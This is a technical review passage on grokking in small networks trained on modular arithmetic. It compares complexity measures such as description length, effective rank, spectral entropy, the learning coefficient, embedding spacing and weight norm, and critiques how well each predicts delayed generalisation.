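O-information describes how neurons share information, while other information-theoretic measures estimate the length of the shortest description of the network itself. A network trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 113 sees about 2,554 pairs. Listing their answers takes 6.8 bits per pair, or about 17,400 bits, while the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more" fits on one line. If a network first stores the list and later switches to the rule, its shortest description should get shorter. A researcher could observe this from training data alone, without knowing the rule.

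### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute it in general, but a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the object, so their combined size is an upper limit. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to neural network weights in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*.

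Compressing the weights directly reveals almost nothing, because most of their digits are noise left over from the random start and from training. In their runs, the size of a file made with bzip2, a standard compression program, hardly changed. They therefore compress a simplified copy of the network:

1. Approximate each weight matrix by one of lower rank. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors along different directions, and these factors are its singular values. The approximation keeps the largest ones until they make up a share τ of the total.
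2. Round every number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
3. Reject the copy if its loss differs from the original's by ε or more.
4. Compress the copy with bzip2, and search for the τ and Δ that give the smallest file.

The low-rank step helps only if a few directions are enough to approximate the matrix well. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, and a rank-k approximation needs 640 × k numbers, so it saves space only up to k = 102. The whole procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression did.

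DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. Description length rose while the networks memorised their training pairs and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their description length stayed high. A larger ε lowered description length throughout training, but it still rose and then fell.

The result depends on the quality of the compression. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large, and it did not show the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay. A flat curve can therefore mean that the compression failed to capture the structure. The main curves come from networks trained with noise added to the weights and a penalty on high rank. Both push the weights towards a form that this procedure compresses well, so the training method probably caused part of the fall.

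The theoretical link to generalisation is an inequality that holds with probability 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the network's complexity and n the number of training examples. With 2,554 examples, it says nothing unless K is at most a few thousand bits. No network in the study was that compressible, including those that generalised perfectly. The inequality gives a reason to expect short descriptions to generalise, but it does not explain why these networks did.

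Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, found a similar drop with a cruder estimate in a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four equally full bins and cut the grid into 4 × 4 blocks. They then added up a precomputed complexity for each distinct block, plus the logarithm of the number of times it occurred. The total was high at step 1,000, when the network had memorised its data, and fell steeply by step 10,000, as it began to generalise. The bins depend only on the order of the weights, so weight decay could not have caused the drop simply by shrinking all the weights by the same factor.

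### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix uses in practice. Each singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values gives a share sᵢ. The spectral entropy of the matrix is H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, and its effective rank is e^H.

| Shares of the singular values | Ordinary rank | Spectral entropy (nats) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
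| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves the shares unchanged, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the weight norm but not the effective rank.

The Fourier circuit predicts the effective rank of the embedding. Each key frequency has a circle that takes up two dimensions, so five frequencies need ten. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so if the five circles are equally large, the embedding has ten equal singular values and an effective rank of 10. A randomly initialised embedding for p = 113 has a rank of up to 113. If the network learns a five-frequency circuit, the effective rank should fall to around 10, which a researcher could see without computing a Fourier transform.

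DeMoss and colleagues found that effective rank fell when regularised networks generalised and stayed near its maximum in unregularised ones. They also penalised spectral entropy during training, and networks trained with this penalty grokked.

### The linear mapping number

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) also uses the exponential of an entropy, but computes it from a different matrix. Its measure, the linear mapping number, extends linear region counts to networks with smooth activations.

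They record the network's outputs at 21 equally spaced points on the straight line from one input to another. For each output they compute r², the share of its variation that a linear fit explains. The average over outputs is the linear connectivity of the two inputs. It is 1 if every output changes at a constant rate and 0 if every output rises and falls symmetrically. The connectivities of all pairs of inputs form a matrix with ones on the diagonal. The absolute values of its eigenvalues, divided by their sum, have an entropy of S bits, and the linear mapping number is 2^S.

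For two inputs with connectivity L, the eigenvalues are 1 + L and 1 − L. The linear mapping number is 1 if L = 1, about 1.75 if L = 0.5, and 2 if L = 0. If the inputs form c equal groups, with perfect connectivity inside each group and none between groups, the linear mapping number is c.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer fully connected networks on addition modulo 31, on composing permutations of four objects, and on the exclusive-or of two five-digit binary numbers. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily after the network had fitted its training data and before it fully generalised. During this stretch it was almost linearly related to test loss, while the weight norm's relation to test loss was more complicated. The two measures can differ widely because a network without nonlinear activations always has a linear mapping number of 1, however large its weights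 are.

On addition, the linear mapping number worked only when the straight lines began at the first hidden layer. When they began at the embedding or the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later change.

On exclusive-or, the linear mapping number rose from 15 to 20 after the network had generalised, then fell again. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest that the network can treat the four possible combinations at each of the five digits separately, which takes 20 mappings, or treat (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, which takes 15. This explanation fits both numbers well, but nobody has checked it against the weights. Even if it is wrong, the rise shows that a network can become more complex while already giving the right answers.

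### A claimed threshold for spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, compute entropy from a network's activity instead of its weights. Every 200 steps, they record the last hidden representation, a list of d = 128 values, for the same 512 training inputs. They compute the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, divide them by their sum to get shares p₁ to p_d, and define the normalised spectral entropy as

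H̃ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d.

H̃ is 1 if the activity varies equally in all 128 directions and 0 if it varies in only one. Five equal circles span ten directions, so they would give log 10 / log 128, or 0.47. These values can't be compared directly with those of DeMoss and colleagues, because covariance eigenvalues behave like squared singular values. For example, singular values of 2 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.89, while their squares give 1.65.

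In the main experiment, Truong and colleagues trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Test accuracy reached 99% at step 14,360 on average. By then H̃ had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609, equivalent to going from about 44 equally used directions to 19. They call 0.609 a critical threshold and write that H̃ crosses it before generalisation in every run, by 1,020 steps on average.

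Their own figures contradict this. The threshold, 0.609, is the average of H̃ at the grokking step, where individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Runs with H̃ above the average at that step reached the threshold only after the network had grokked. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different signal, the first drop in H̃ of more than 0.05 within five evaluations. That drop preceded the grokking step in all ten runs, which is a more modest but still useful result. H̃ continued to fall slowly after the grokking step, so some of the compression happens after grokking.

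Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of steps remaining:

steps left ≈ 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65.

At H̃ = 0.709, it predicts grokking in about 5,500 steps, but the 95% interval for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way, so the network could grok at any point from immediately to 11,500 steps later. The entropy gap still explained about half of the variance in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the weight norm.

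The reported forecast error of 4.1% is weak evidence of precision because it applies to the last step before grokking, when predicting that the network will grok immediately would be almost exactly right. The reported advance warning of 12,370 steps is also of limited use. It starts when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true grokking step, and nobody can recognise that moment without knowing the true step.

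To test whether falling entropy drives generalisation, they replaced each representation during training with 90% of itself plus 10% of another input's representation.

| Condition | Networks that grokked | Mean grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with weights rescaled to the normal norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

Entropy stayed higher under mixing, and Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy, rather than the weight norm, is the main driver of the delay. They do not call the evidence fully causal, because mixing may disturb training in other ways.

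That reservation matters because mixing does not raise entropy directly. If the two inputs are unrelated, the mixed representations have a covariance matrix 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original, so all eigenvalues shrink by the same factor and H̃ stays the same. Mixing can keep entropy high only by changing how the network learns, and mixing in part of a wrong answer is likely to slow learning regardless of entropy. The extra delay with rescaled weights also suggests that controlling the norm had its own effect.

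A companion measure, Fourier alignment, connects entropy to the circuit. Truong and colleagues take the ten directions in which the representation varies most, find each one's strongest correlation with any cosine or sine wave in a + b, and average the ten values. In five further runs, alignment rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.62 at the grokking step while entropy fell, and the average correlation between the two was −0.82. Two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will always correlate strongly, so the size of the correlation is less informative than the rise in alignment. Alignment may also understate the Fourier structure, because a perfect wave halfway between a cosine and a sine correlates only 0.71 with either.

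### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures a solution's complexity by how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from it. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

| Loss near the solution | Volume with loss below ε | λ |
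|---|---|---|
| x² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x² + y² | πε | 1 |
| x², with a second weight y that has no effect | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Each direction in weight space along which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ. A direction along which the loss doesn't change adds 0, and an unusually flat one adds something in between. So 2λ is the effective number of weights.

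For a solution with average loss L on n training examples, singular learning theory defines a free energy of about nL + λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. Solutions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability. If two solutions fit 1,000 examples equally well but one has a λ lower by 2, that one is about 1,000², or a million, times more probable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) points out that n is the size of the training set, which does not change during grokking. The theory therefore predicts which solution is preferable, but not when training will reach it.

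They derive the coefficient for two-layer networks whose K neurons square their inputs. For a typical solution that has learned its features, it is

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Increasing the input weights and correspondingly decreasing the output weights leaves the function unchanged, so one direction in each neuron's weight space has no effect. For a memorising network whose hidden weights are still random, only the output weights count towards λ, which lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

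Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a higher coefficient to a lower one, but these formulas give the generalising solution the higher coefficient. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, it is 80,896, compared with at most 27,136 for the memorising solution. The comparison is unfair because the memorising figure treats the hidden layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues add that a solution with fewer distinct neurons has a lower coefficient, but the network would have to use fewer than 344 of its 1,024 neurons to get below 27,136. Their measurements suggest that it does not, because the final coefficient grew in proportion to K.

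The measured curve supports their account better than the formulas do. Researchers estimate λ by moving the trained weights randomly near the solution and averaging the rise in training loss. Across 100 networks with p = 53, the estimate rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed. The total curvature of the loss, a simpler quantity, followed almost the same course until the end of grokking, after which it rose while the estimate continued to fall.

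*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the learning coefficient with another entropy-based measure, the effective number of features. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The effective number is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activity. On addition modulo 53, this number dropped sharply when the network generalised, while the coefficient declined smoothly. The two still had a correlation of 0.91, so highly correlated measures can change at different times.

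Other results make the coefficient look less dependable. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. He tested whether the drop in free energy between memorising and generalising predicts how long grokking takes. The relation had the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a footnote, he reports that when the task was fitting a sine-like curve, a wide network meant to memorise had a lower coefficient than a simple model built from Fourier waves, which reverses the expected ranking.

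Estimating the coefficient also takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) used 4,400 forward and backward passes per checkpoint, and cites recommendations of 10,000 to a million. On small linear models, after tuning against the known values, its estimates averaged 99% of those values. On 101 grokked modular-addition transformers of four widths, the estimate did not vary with width, even with nine times as much sampling. Nobody knows the true values for these transformers, but the result contrasts with the steady growth that Cullen and colleagues found in their simpler networks.

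Zhang and colleagues derived the largest drop in the learning coefficient in the literature, from p²/2 to p/2, for a simplified model rather than measuring it on a neural network. The model has one weight for each pair of frequencies, or p² weights. A built-in rule sets small weights to zero, and half the number of remaining weights stands in for the coefficient. When only the weights for the p pairs of matching frequencies remain, as addition requires, this value falls to p/2. The rule guarantees pressure towards fewer weights, and they present the application to transformers as a hypothesis.

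### Low complexity and the right rule

You can't tell from any of these measures which rule a network has found. In the embedding made of five equal circles, shuffling the numbers around the circles only reorders the rows of the matrix, so the singular values do not change and the effective rank is still 10. But adding the angles no longer adds the numbers. Entropy at the grokking step also differs little between operations. Truong and colleagues report 0.605 for addition and 0.589 for both subtraction and multiplication, from five runs each.

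A network can also become simple without generalising. Truong and colleagues trained a fully connected network on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The failure was visible in Fourier alignment, which never rose above about 0.05, but computing that measure requires knowing the form of the correct solution. They suggest that fully connected networks are poorly suited to learning Fourier features. This cannot be true in general, because the fully connected networks of Liu, Zhong and Tegmark generalised on addition modulo 31.

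An untrained network is also simple. Setting all its weights to zero would barely change its loss, so the method of DeMoss and colleagues gives it a very short description. The linear connectivities that Liu, Zhong and Tegmark measured were high at the start of training, which is another sign of simplicity. Low complexity is a good sign only if the network also fits its training data, and even then the network may have learned a wrong rule.

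In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when the simplest solution that fits the training data is also the correct one, where the simplest solution is the one with the smallest total weight. Their tasks are square tables in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column, as in an addition table. They proved that for addition modulo q, and for a wide family of related operations, even the least accurate of the smallest-weight solutions approaches perfect accuracy as the table grows, as long as training covers a fixed share of the table. For a table chosen at random, no method given only part of it can reliably reach any fixed accuracy on the rest.

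In 30 runs on 97-symbol addition tables with shuffled rows, columns and symbols, every network memorised and then generalised. In 24 runs on tables of the same size built from random matchings, the networks fitted their training data but ended with less than 0.14% accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give about 1%. Accuracy can fall below chance because a symbol already seen in the same row or column is always wrong. Gu, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that these trained networks had reached the smallest possible weights.

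The shuffled tables also show that simplicity depends on how a table is described. Written as a polynomial, one shuffled version of addition has 9,118 terms, about as many as a random table, but a network can accommodate the shuffling by reordering its embeddings and outputs, without needing larger weights.

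## The view that the measures stand in for something simpler

Some researchers think the measures described so far indirectly track one slow process, the drift of the weights under weight decay or other regularisation after the network has fitted its training data. If they are right, restricted loss, local complexity and effective rank all change for the same reason, and a simpler number, such as the spacing of the embeddings or the overall size of the weights, could replace them.

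### Slow drift among solutions that fit

The theory behind this view is fairly well developed. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with a very small weight decay λ has two stages. The weights first go almost exactly where they would without weight decay, to a set of solutions where the training loss is flat. After a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along this set towards a smaller norm. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that, when the learning rate and weight decay are very small, gradient descent after memorisation in effect minimises the weight norm while keeping the training loss at zero. It also derives a formula for how the first-layer weights of a two-layer network change during this stage. Simulated training with this formula reproduced both the delay before generalisation and the features the network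 learns, so the features can be a by-product of shrinking weights.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the delay between memorisation and generalisation for linear models with weak regularisation. The delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight-decay strength and β is the share of each step's momentum that carries over to the next. The measured delay on modular addition followed the same scaling. If a single timescale governs the process, any quantity that changes during the delay will seem to track progress.

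### Evenly spaced embeddings

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu and colleagues propose a specific version of this view for arithmetic modulo a prime. They argue that weight decay evens out the numbers' embeddings, φ(i). A network that has fitted its training pairs should give nearly the same sum φ(i) + φ(j) to all pairs with the same answer, and evened-out embeddings let it do this with smaller weights.

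Evenly distributed embeddings are not enough for perfect accuracy, however. According to the theory, a network normally answers an unseen pair correctly only if a training pair with the same answer lies nearby in the table, with distance counted in steps along rows and columns. How the training pairs are spread across the table therefore limits the accuracy that grokking can reach.

Gu and colleagues conclude that earlier measures succeed because they capture some aspect of evenness. Large Fourier components indicate a periodic, and so regular, arrangement of the numbers. Local complexity records how weight decay moves test points towards training points with the same label. In place of both they propose the main embedding difference, or MED, which is the mean distance between the embeddings of successive numbers:

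MED = (1/p) Σᵢ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖, with i running from 0 to p − 1 and φ(p) = φ(0).

Computing MED takes one pass over the embedding matrix and requires neither key frequencies nor a radius. It was tested on addition with p = 47, 97, 211 and 379, using a random 30% of the pairs for training in each run. MED and test loss followed similar curves in all four runs, and also for several other operations, including subtraction and multiplication. The curves were compared by eye, with no figure given for their correlation or for how many epochs MED leads test loss.

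Some of their own results fit less well. When they added layers to the transformer, test accuracy fluctuated sharply while MED kept falling. At p = 43, doubling the embedding dimension from 512 to 1,024 lowered MED's minimum by about a quarter without noticeably improving generalisation.

The proof also has gaps. It minimises the weights for one answer at a time, and the best solution it finds gives every number the same embedding, so the network would be unable to tell numbers apart. The condition on sums also fails for the Fourier circuit. For example, when p = 7, 1 + 1 and 5 + 4 both have the answer 2. On the circle for k = 1, the embeddings of 1 and 1 add up to a vector of length 2 at 51.4°, while the embeddings of 5 and 4 add up to a vector of length 1.80 in the opposite direction, at 231.4°. The circuit still gets both answers right because its neurons multiply the inputs, which doubles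 each angle and gives the same direction, 102.9°, for both.

### Does MED measure evenness or size?

The following calculation is not from Gu and colleagues or any other paper. It applies MED to an idealised version of the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, in which every embedding has length 1 and consists of equally large circles, one for each of the K key frequencies. The squared distance between neighbours is then the same all the way round:

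‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖² = 2 − (2/K) Σₖ cos(2πk/p).

The main network has p = 113 and uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The five cosines add up to −1.97, so the squared distance is 2.79 and the root-mean-square distance is 1.67. Vectors in random directions are typically perpendicular, which puts them 1.41 apart.

| Embeddings of length 1, p = 113 | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.41 |
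| Circles at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 1.67 |
| Circles at 2, 9, 19 and 31 (another seed) | 0.95 |
| Circles at 40, 44 and 53 (another seed) | 1.89 |

All three sets of circles are perfectly regular and support the same algorithm, but their spacing differs by a factor of two. In the main network, neighbours move further apart as the circuit replaces random embeddings. In such a network, MED can fall only if the embeddings also shrink, here by more than 15%. The real circles are not exactly equal in size, but moderate differences would not remove the problem.

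This is because i and i + 1 have no special relationship in modular addition. Multiplying every number by the same constant turns a correct sum modulo p into another correct sum, so when numbers are given to the network as abstract symbols, nothing in the task favors placing 5 closer to 6 than to 50. Averaged over all 56 frequencies, the squared distance is 2.02, almost the same as for random directions.

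MED may therefore follow test loss because it tracks the length of the embeddings. It reportedly tracked test loss for multiplication as well, which also suggests this. The nonzero numbers modulo p behave under multiplication like the numbers under addition modulo p − 1, but in a different order. For p = 7, a suitable order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A network that places them on circles in this order would not generally keep i and i + 1 close. Dividing MED by the average embedding length would separate spacing from size, but Gu and colleagues do not report this.

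Their better evidence for regularity comes from an experiment in which they replaced the random initial embeddings with shifted copies of one random vector. Networks then began to grok in about half as many epochs. This suggests that a regular arrangement helps, but MED would hardly detect this kind of regularity, since shifted copies of a random vector are about as far apart as unrelated random vectors.

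### Cutting pieces out of the table

Gu and colleagues tested whether the spread of the training pairs limits accuracy by removing a square or a strip of rows from the table for p = 97. They trained on a random 30% of what was left and tested on everything else. With nothing removed, the network reached 100% accuracy. The shares below follow from their description of the cuts.

| Part removed | Share of all pairs removed | Share used for training | Highest test accuracy |
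|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 31 × 31 | 10% | 27% | 99% |
| Square, 46 × 46 | 22% | 23% | 79% |
| Square, 61 × 61 | 40% | 18% | 57% |
| Strip, 41 rows | 42% | 17% | 90% |
| Strip, 61 rows | 63% | 11% | 33% |
| Strip, 68 rows | 70% | 9% | 8% |

Larger cuts also leave fewer training pairs, and the results include no random training sets of the same sizes for comparison. But size can't be the whole explanation. The largest square and the smallest strip leave almost the same amount of training data, yet accuracy is 57% with the square and 90% with the strip, so the arrangement of the data clearly matters.

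Nearness in the table is a less convincing reason. The network trained without the 41-row strip must have answered at least 80% of the test pairs inside the strip correctly, even if it got every test pair outside it right. Some pairs in the strip were more than 30 steps from any training pair with the same answer, in a table 97 wide. The mirror image of a missing pair may be more useful than its neighbours. When a strip of rows is removed, the network never trains on 20 + 70 but may train on 70 + 20, whereas removing the square leaves out both orders of any pair of small numbers.

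For some operations, accuracy stayed below 100% even with random training pairs. On i² + ij + j², raising the training share from 50% to 70% improved test accuracy, but only because there were fewer unseen pairs. The number the network got right hardly changed. Weight decay acts on the network throughout training, so regularisation alone cannot determine how well a network ends up generalising.

### The weight norm as a measure

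If MED partly measures size, an obvious alternative is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Computing it requires no knowledge of the task. Liu and colleagues made the classic case for it in *Omnigrok* (2022). They fixed the norm at different values, minimised the training loss at each, and plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training curve looks like an L, high for small norms and flat near zero for large ones. The test curve looks like a U, with its lowest point near some norm w_c. A network that starts above w_c soon fits its training data, and weight decay then slowly brings its norm down to w_c.

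If weight decay alone shrinks the weights at rate γ, a network starting at norm w₀ takes ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps to reach w_c. Starting from twice w_c, this is about 690 steps at a rate of 0.001 per step and about 6,900 at a tenth of that rate. For the transformer on addition modulo 113, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. Its norm peaked during overfitting and ended below its initial value, which Liu and colleagues explain by saying that a network needs larger weights while its embeddings are disordered. Starting with smaller weights and holding the norm constant almost eliminated the delay.

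Recent measurements partly support this view. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that five networks of the same width, with one seed each, had similar average weight sizes at the grokking step, varying by about 15%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the weight norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two. The median ratio was 0.42, but the middle half of runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, too widely for the ratio to signal generalisation precisely. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would grok, but networks whose norm fell faster tended to grok earlier.

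Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) manipulated the weight norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Their two-layer networks, trained on addition modulo 59, normally grokked at a norm of about 54.6, almost regardless of the amount of training data. At a point between memorisation and grokking, the researchers began rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

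| Norm held, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median grokking step |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The weight norm strongly affects when networks grok, but no particular norm is necessary, because the networks grokked at every norm tested. The delay before grokking grew exponentially as the norm increased from 0.85 to 1.15. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, since training soon restored the usual norm.

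These runs also show why the norm is a poor progress measure even where it has a causal effect. A network with a constant norm still moves from memorising to generalising, so something other than the norm must be changing. The same problem arises in Lin and Wang's plateaus, where the norm stayed nearly constant without a clamp.

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) periodically rescaled weights to keep the norm roughly constant, and their networks generalised quickly and consistently. They attribute this to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. This cannot explain all of the effect in the table, because raising the learning rate eightfold roughly halved the delay there, while lowering the norm from 1.30 to 0.85 shortened it by a factor of 19.

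The effect also depends on the architecture. Layer normalisation rescales activations, so the size of most weights does not affect the output. In a transformer with layer normalisation, Truong, Doan and colleagues found that the total weight norm at grokking varied with the amount of training data, and only the norm of the final output matrix stayed consistent.

### Grokking while the norm rises

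A more basic objection is that weight decay is only one kind of regularisation. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced it with either an ℓ₁ or a nuclear norm penalty. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and penalising it favours weights of exactly zero, while the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and penalising it favours low rank. Networks trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased while the network generalised.

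A small example shows how the ordinary (ℓ₂) norm can rise as a model moves from a wrong solution to the right one. Suppose the true weights (x₁, x₂) are (0, 1) and the only training example requires x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Of all the weights that fit, the incorrect pair (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest ℓ₂ norm, 0.89, while the true weights have an ℓ₂ norm of 1. But the true weights have the smallest ℓ₁ norm, 1 compared with 1.2, so an ℓ₁ penalty finds them.

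Notsawo and colleagues found the same on a larger scale when they trained networks to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak ℓ₁ penalty, the network fitted the measurements and much later recovered the list. With weight decay alone and large initial weights, the error fell abruptly late in training, but the network never recovered the list. They call this "grokking without understanding". The norm can thus fall and the error suddenly improve without real generalisation.

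The regularisers share a timescale. Notsawo and colleagues proved, under certain conditions on the loss, that training first fits the data and then lowers the penalty over a period proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is here the strength of the penalty. This supports the idea that regularisation drives a slow process, but not that one number tracks that process in every network.

The norm can also rise without explicit regularisation. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay. The norm rose continuously and the networks still grokked. Singh et al. take this as evidence against the account in which weight decay removes memorised answers during cleanup. It shows at least that networks can grok without cleanup by weight decay.

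### A delay with no circuit to find

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that delayed generalisation can occur in ridge regression, a linear model trained on squared error plus a penalty on squared weights. The model's features are fixed, so it cannot build a circuit.

The delay arises because the training examples do not constrain every direction in weight space. Suppose two weights both start at 1, the target is always zero, and the only training input is (1, 0). The training error then depends only on the first weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, each step multiplies the first weight by 0.8999 and the second by 0.9999. The squared training error drops below 0.01 after 22 steps. The squared error on the unseen input (0, 1), which depends only on the second weight, takes about 23,000 steps to drop below 0.01.

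Xu and colleagues extended this from a zero target to any target that the model can represent, given enough examples and many more weights than examples. Their upper bound on the time to fit the training data does not depend on the weight decay λ, while their lower bound on the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ. Simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 weights closely followed both bounds. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on the zero target responded similarly to changes in the settings.

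If the features are the inputs, this model computes one linear function everywhere. It has no region boundaries, so its local complexity is zero throughout training, and it has no key frequencies to keep or delete. So a long delay is not evidence that a hidden mechanism is forming.

The example is still easier than modular addition. Its test error falls by the same small proportion at every step from the beginning, and the curve looks flat and then steep mainly because researchers plot training time on a logarithmic scale. The test loss already tracks progress smoothly, so there is no hidden progress for another measure to reveal. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the test loss stayed flat for thousands of epochs while excluded loss rose.

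### What remains of the view

The claim about timing has the strongest support. Regularisation often determines how long the delay lasts, in both linear models and ordinary networks and with several kinds of penalty. A steady drift during the delay is therefore not enough evidence for a measure.

The measures do not all reflect one quantity. If they did, two of them should rarely disagree, but in the spectral entropy study, Truong and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between entropy and the weight norm across ten runs. Some checkpoints had nearly identical norms but very different entropies and test accuracies. Comparing checkpoints of equal norm tests a measure more fairly than checking whether it moves during the plateau, because a measure that only reflects shrinking weights would not distinguish those checkpoints.

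## Which measures move before test accuracy rises, and which after

Many quantities change before test accuracy does, and memorisation is the simplest example. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 transformers on nine tasks, and all but one grokked. Each of those 179 networks reached 99% training accuracy before it grokked, and on every task memorisation had a longer average lead than the measure under study. But networks that memorise and never generalise also reach 99% training accuracy, so reaching it does not show that a network will grok.

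### What a fair test needs

A researcher who chooses an alarm threshold after seeing the curves can usually find one that the measure crosses before test accuracy rises. *ILDR* (2026) avoids this by choosing its threshold in a sweep on one held-out seed and keeping it the same in every experiment. Its alarm goes off when a measure computed on unseen examples passes 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, so it can't warn of grokking that happens before then.

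A test also needs runs that never grok, since false alarms can only occur in those runs. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) included 12 such runs along with five that grokked on modular addition. They tracked a transformer's log-probabilities for the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. In each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule to how these values changed and compared the rule's error with the run's own baseline.

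| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected in advance | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error above 10 times baseline in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The middle row shows the rule they fixed beforehand, which produced ten alarms, four of them correct. Since 5 of the 17 runs grokked, an alarm raised the probability of grokking only from 29% to 40%. The 95% interval for the median lead was also wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

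These results are weak, but most early-warning studies don't report enough to reveal such weaknesses. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) points out that an earlier set of spectral warning signs was reported without lead times or false-alarm rates. Its own spectral indicator, which needed no labels, failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

The measure also needs a null comparison, meaning the values it takes when the network has learned nothing. This comparison must be hard enough that the measure could fail it, and random noise is often too easy. On one of Sivasankar's tasks, 95% of random-noise samples scored below 0.08, while 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.40. A score of 0.3 would therefore be well above the noise but not unusual for an untrained network.

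### Short pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang, whose short pulses of weight decay revealed hidden movement on the plateau, worked in five steps:

1. Save the complete state of training at some point on the plateau, including the optimiser's memory and the random-number generator.
2. Make ten copies and change the weight decay of each for 500 epochs. Five copies get an increase of between 0.05 and 0.25, and five get a decrease of the same sizes.
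3. Restore the original weight decay and train each copy until it generalises, or until epoch 40,000.
4. Compare each copy's generalisation time with that of the undisturbed run.
5. Repeat from a starting point 25 epochs later.

The 70 baseline runs required 239,260 copies. In the main task, parity matching, the inputs are two numbers from 0 to 47, and the network trains on 267 distinct pairs out of 2,304. The normal weight decay was 5, so the pulses changed it by only 1% to 5%.

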